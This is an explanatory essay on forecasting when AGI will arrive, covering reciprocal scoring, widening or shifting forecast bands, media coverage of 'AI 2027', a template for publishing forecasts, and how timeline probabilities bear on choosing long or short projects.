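Reciprocal scoring does not require waiting for the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Each person forecasts the other team's median answer and wins more money the closer they get. The idea is that people who expect the other team to work hard and aim for the truth can best match its answer by doing the same.

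Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the modelling, and everyone who does it expects others who do it to reach the same answer, the only stable outcome is 500 million.

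In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different incentives. Those scored against other forecasters did as well as those scored against what happened, and both groups did better than people with no incentive to be accurate. The researchers then used the first scoring method with highly accurate forecasters to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can check such estimates directly, because they involve policies that might not have happened.

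Reciprocal scoring assumes that the forecasters have no shared bias. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics will score better by matching that optimism. Karger and colleagues answer that this is a poor strategy when everyone has a strong record, since such people have been well calibrated on many subjects. Their answer is less convincing for AI, where superforecasters have underestimated progress. A team member who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks the other team will say 2047 has an incentive to say 2047. Two teams recruited from the AI safety summit would probably agree on a much earlier date, and reciprocal scoring could not show which pair of teams was right.

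Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team is therefore likely to find an obscure article, but not to learn about an unreleased model that only its developers have seen.

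Reciprocal scoring is therefore best used to make people think hard about distant dates such as 2076, for which no other incentive exists. Asking each team for its 10% and 90% dates as well as its median would give people a reason to think about the width of the band. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also suggest using the method to judge how informative a short-term question would be. They acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

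### Correcting a band that is too narrow

A forecaster who has predicted the dates of other events can use her record to adjust her band for AGI. Suppose her past 80% bands contained the answer only half the time, with misses on both sides. If her errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an 80% band should extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, but hers extended only 0.67. She should therefore make her 80% band for AGI about 1.9 times as wide on that scale (1.28/0.67).

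The stretching uses a log scale for time. The midpoint of an AGI band from 5 to 40 years is √(5 × 40), or about 14 years, and each end is a factor of 2.83 away. Raising that factor to the power 1.9 gives 7.2, so the new band runs from 14/7.2 to 14 × 7.2, or about 2 to 100 years.

If nearly all the misses are on one side, she should shift the whole band instead of stretching it. If the events had usually come before her bands began, her dates would be too late. With the same bell curve and a 50% hit rate, she should then divide the time from the forecast to each date by about 2.8. If the events had usually come after her bands ended, she should multiply it by the same factor.

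| Band | By 5 years | By 20 years | By 50 years | By 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5 to 40 years | 10% | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| Stretched, 2 to 100 years | 25% | 59% | 79% | 90% |
| Moved earlier, 2 to 14 years | 49% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Moved later, 14 to 112 years | 1% | 20% | 61% | 87% |

So the same 50% hit rate can lead to a five-year probability of 1%, 25% or 49%, depending on where the misses fell. Stretching the band raises the chance of AGI within five years from 10% to 25%, which may surprise someone who thinks a wider band is more cautious. If she gives some probability to "never", she should stretch only the part of the forecast that assumes AGI arrives. If she gives "never" 15%, the stretched row becomes 21%, 50%, 67% and 76%.

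To see which correction applies, she can write down, for each event that has happened, the probability she had given to its happening by the date it did. If these numbers bunch near both 0% and 100%, she should stretch her bands. If most of them fall on one side of 50%, she should shift her bands. She should include only bands whose far end has passed. Otherwise her record will include the events that came early but not those still to come, and her dates will seem too late even if they are right.

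A small record is not enough for an exact correction. With five hits in ten bands, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%, and the stretch needed to correct for it could be anywhere from almost none to about 4.5 times. Prieto found that predictions made with over 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of them. A forecaster with ten bands might stretch by 1.4 times instead of 1.9, and revise the factor as more results come in. Stretching by 1.4 turns a band of 5 to 40 years into roughly 3 to 60.

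Recent forecasts of AI test scores mostly expected progress too late, while the predicted AGI dates that have already passed were all too early. Neither record is similar enough to a new AGI forecast to justify dividing or multiplying every date by 2.8. Unless a forecaster's own past errors are mainly in one direction, widening the range moderately is easier to defend than moving all of it earlier or later.

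## Stating the forecast and acting on it

Most people who ask a forecaster when AGI is coming want a year rather than a probability distribution. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that naming a year usually does harm. Listeners take it too exactly and complain once it has passed. They may then dismiss the forecaster, and perhaps everyone else who warned about AI, even if most of the forecast's probability was on later years. Ord relies on his own judgement and cites no experiment, but the reception of *AI 2027* supports him.

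A single number can also make people who agree seem to disagree. People who worry about AI often say it could transform the world within a few years, while more cautious people say 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own curve, which gives a 10% chance to the next three years, large enough to matter, and about 19% to the period between 10 and 20 years from now (interpolated as before).

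Answering "nobody knows" leaves out useful information. Ord imagines a policymaker who has finally understood Kokotajlo's distribution and concludes that AGI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. That describes the range fairly, but the distribution also gave a 63% chance of AGI by January 2033, which a policymaker would surely want to know.

For people who don't think in distributions, Ord has suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Giving two dates is better than giving one, but these dates are too early for some of those forecasters. LEAP's experts give only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and Ord's own forecast is barely above 50% by 2040.

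### How an illustrative year became a prediction

*AI 2027* aims to tell a concrete story. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says his group knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Shortly before publication, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. The group mentioned the new median in a footnote but kept the story's dates, because changing them would have taken a lot of time and made little difference to the story's implications.

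In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Antena 3's Romanian summary, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, mentions that 2027 was only a "most likely" date and that other members of the group expected a later one, but its headline omits both caveats. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called 2027 a "central estimate", although Kokotajlo had said that the group's timelines were already longer than that when it published its forecast.

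The writers were partly responsible. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario "our best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They did not add a note to the opening page explaining that 2027 was the most likely year, and that their median forecasts were later, until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that it did not report those medians very prominently.

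The single year in the title of "AI 2027" probably also attracted more readers than a range such as "2027–2047" would have. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its readers included Vice President JD Vance. Writers can still use a specific year if they state its probability beside it, for example "one way AGI could arrive in 2027, which we think is less likely than not".

Specific dates also make a scenario easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. Estimating the pace is more informative than judging only whether 2027 was right or wrong.

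### A template

A published forecast needs eight entries. The ones below are for Maria, the imaginary forecaster from earlier.

| Entry | Maria's forecast |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AGI, under the specification given earlier, with its full wording attached |
| Date of forecast | October 2026 |
| Conditions | None. The figures allow for war, regulation and pauses |
| Probabilities | 12% by October 2031, 38% by 2046, 65% by 2076, 85% by 2126 |
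| Never share | 8%, plus 7% for an arrival after 2126 |
| Own or deferring view | The figures above are her own view. With one-third of the weight on Ord's forecast they become 15%, 46%, 70% and 87% |
| Main reasons | Recent gains could carry over to most office work within 20 years, but they could also stall. A permanent ban or a very hard remaining problem could delay AGI for centuries |
| What would change the numbers | AI meeting the professional standard in at least 5 of 50 sampled occupations by October 2027 would raise the 2031 figure to 35%. Falling short would lower it to 3% |

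The sixth entry should also show how much work went into the forecast, because this makes it much more useful to a reader than a bare "median 2030". *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives some example answers, including one from a person who put their own numbers into someone else's model after 30 minutes' thought and isn't sure they accept its assumptions.

The figures in the last entry come from the same kind of calculation as the wide forecaster's earlier figures. Maria thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing the occupation test if AGI is coming by 2031, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

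Suppose the forecaster who earlier mixed a fast world, a slow world and a "never" world says, "AGI is about 13 years away, though nobody really knows." This states the forecast badly. The 13 years run to late 2039, the forecaster's conditional median, which leaves out the 15% chance that AGI never arrives. The ordinary median, which includes that chance, is 2046. A reader can't tell which median is meant or what counts as AGI, and the forecaster takes back the estimate by adding "though nobody really knows."

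A corrected version might read: "As of October 2026, I give AGI a 24% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2046, 67% by 2076 and 78% by 2126. I think there is a 15% chance it never arrives. By AGI I mean affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. These figures are my own and allow for war and regulation. I would raise the 2031 and 2046 figures if AI began passing blind tests against professionals in several occupations." If an editor has room for only one sentence, it should be "about a 1 in 4 chance within five years, and even odds within 20", because that is hard to reduce to a headline with a single year.

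### A book that takes five years

Ord applies such a forecast to his own decision about whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He used to think it was too late to start one. But he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at only about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Writing it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do at least a quarter more good than work he could finish right away.

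Toby Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI. He told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, which matters little if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. His examples of slow projects that grew enormously include Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago. But he chose successful examples, and someone choosing a project today also has to consider the slow projects that failed.

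Ord also wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early AGI than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk do this, and may even be betting on an early date. Individuals don't each need to hedge, provided that their combined work covers every plausible period. Someone well placed to achieve something this year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it.

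Plans for a late arrival should also rely less on current conditions. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips. A project that depends on knowing particular officials or executives could lose most of its value before AGI arrives.

### Picking a date and waiting for certainty

Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date in a wide forecast is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

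The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which he thinks is unlikely to happen before AI is already changing the world. If a government needs five years to set up a regulator, his curve gives transformative AI a 21% chance of arriving first if the work starts now, and a 43% chance if it starts in five years.

The government might also learn little by waiting. If five years passed without transformative AI or any other relevant news, Ord's 80% band would widen, running from about a year and a half to about 120 years ahead. Time alone does not narrow a forecast like this one, though in practice there would be other news.

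### Does work matter more if AGI comes soon?

Replying to Ord's essay on LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, because their effort would achieve more if AI arrives soon. In that case, fewer people would be working on the problem and the danger would be greater. Today's companies and methods would also still be relevant, so useful work would be easier to target. He adds that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while the reverse is less often true.

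His probabilities also differ from Ord's. He gives AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years. The table shows how both differences affect how many times more good a five-year project must do than a quick alternative. It assumes that the five-year project achieves nothing if AI comes first and that the alternative works whenever AI arrives. Leverage is how much more a given amount of work matters if AI comes within five years than if it comes later.

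| Chance of arrival within five years | Equal leverage | 3 times the leverage | 10 times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (Maria) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% (Ord) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2 | 4 | 11 |

At Ord's 20%, a slow project that would do ten times as much good is worth choosing in every column. At Greenblatt's 50% and ten times the leverage, it is narrowly not worth choosing. If the slow project would do only twice as much good, the choice depends heavily on both the probability and the leverage.

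Assuming that an unfinished project achieves nothing undervalues some research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could help people direct the AI systems that take over the work. If an unfinished project keeps 30% of its value, the required multiple for Ord at ten times the leverage falls from 3.5 to 2.

The blog Multiplier applies leverage to a career choice by asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which could be years before or after AI reaches any particular milestone. Greenblatt endorsed rough shares for four periods. The blog multiplied each share by a guess at leverage, then rescaled the results to total 100%.

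| Period | Share of important decisions | Relative leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Someone is choosing between starting work at once and spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036. Before weighting, starting at once covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points' worth of decisions and the degree covers 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. After weighting, starting at once is better, at about 87 to 61.

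The blog says its multipliers may be totally wrong because it adapted them from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But the student should skip the degree even if leverage is far below 3, as long as work before 2029 matters more than 1.2 times as much as work from 2029 to 2036. If it matters 3 times as much, the degree would have to double her yearly effectiveness to be worth taking.

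It is also unclear whether early work has more leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people who work on AI risk more time to gather money, staff and understanding. If their resources grow by 10–25% a year, as the effective altruism community's have, they will be two to six times as large after eight years. This growth helps people who are saving for later, but it also makes each additional person's work less scarce.

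Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. By the note's two estimates, that future is 29% or 54% more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Work aimed at a 2027 arrival therefore has to reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more to be as valuable as work aimed at 2035. If someone also thinks a 2035 arrival is twice as likely, the work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much.

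The note suggests that experienced people who can start today should focus on AGI arriving early, funders on it arriving nearer 2035, and people trying to improve the world after AGI on it arriving around 2045. Its estimates are rough, and it warns that the result could have been reversed if they had been made on a different day. But the distinction between kinds of work seems right, and it weakens Greenblatt's advice as a rule for most people. His argument is strongest for researchers who already know what they would do this year.

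### What a band of 3 to 100 years settles

People often complain that a band as wide as Ord's, from 3 to 100 years, is uninformative, which is partly fair if the forecaster publishes only the band. Ord's median of 12 years gives a 62% chance of AGI by year 20. By the same interpolation, the same band with a median of 40 years would give only about 37%. Publishing probabilities at fixed dates removes that ambiguity, and Ord's probabilities are enough to settle some decisions.

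| Decision | Relevant figure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should a government prepare an emergency plan for the next three years? | 10% by year 3 | Yes, if the plan would prevent losses more than 10 times its cost |
| Should everyone abandon projects that take five years? | 21% by year 5 | No |
| Can a 20-year pension or energy plan ignore transformative AI? | 62% by year 20 | No |
| Should someone choose a five-year project that would do twice as much good as a quick one? | 20% within five years, and leverage | Not settled |

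On Ord's figures, the slow project in the last row is the better choice if early work has less than four times the leverage of later work. Nobody has measured that ratio, and lowering the far end of the band from 100 years to 60 would not help.
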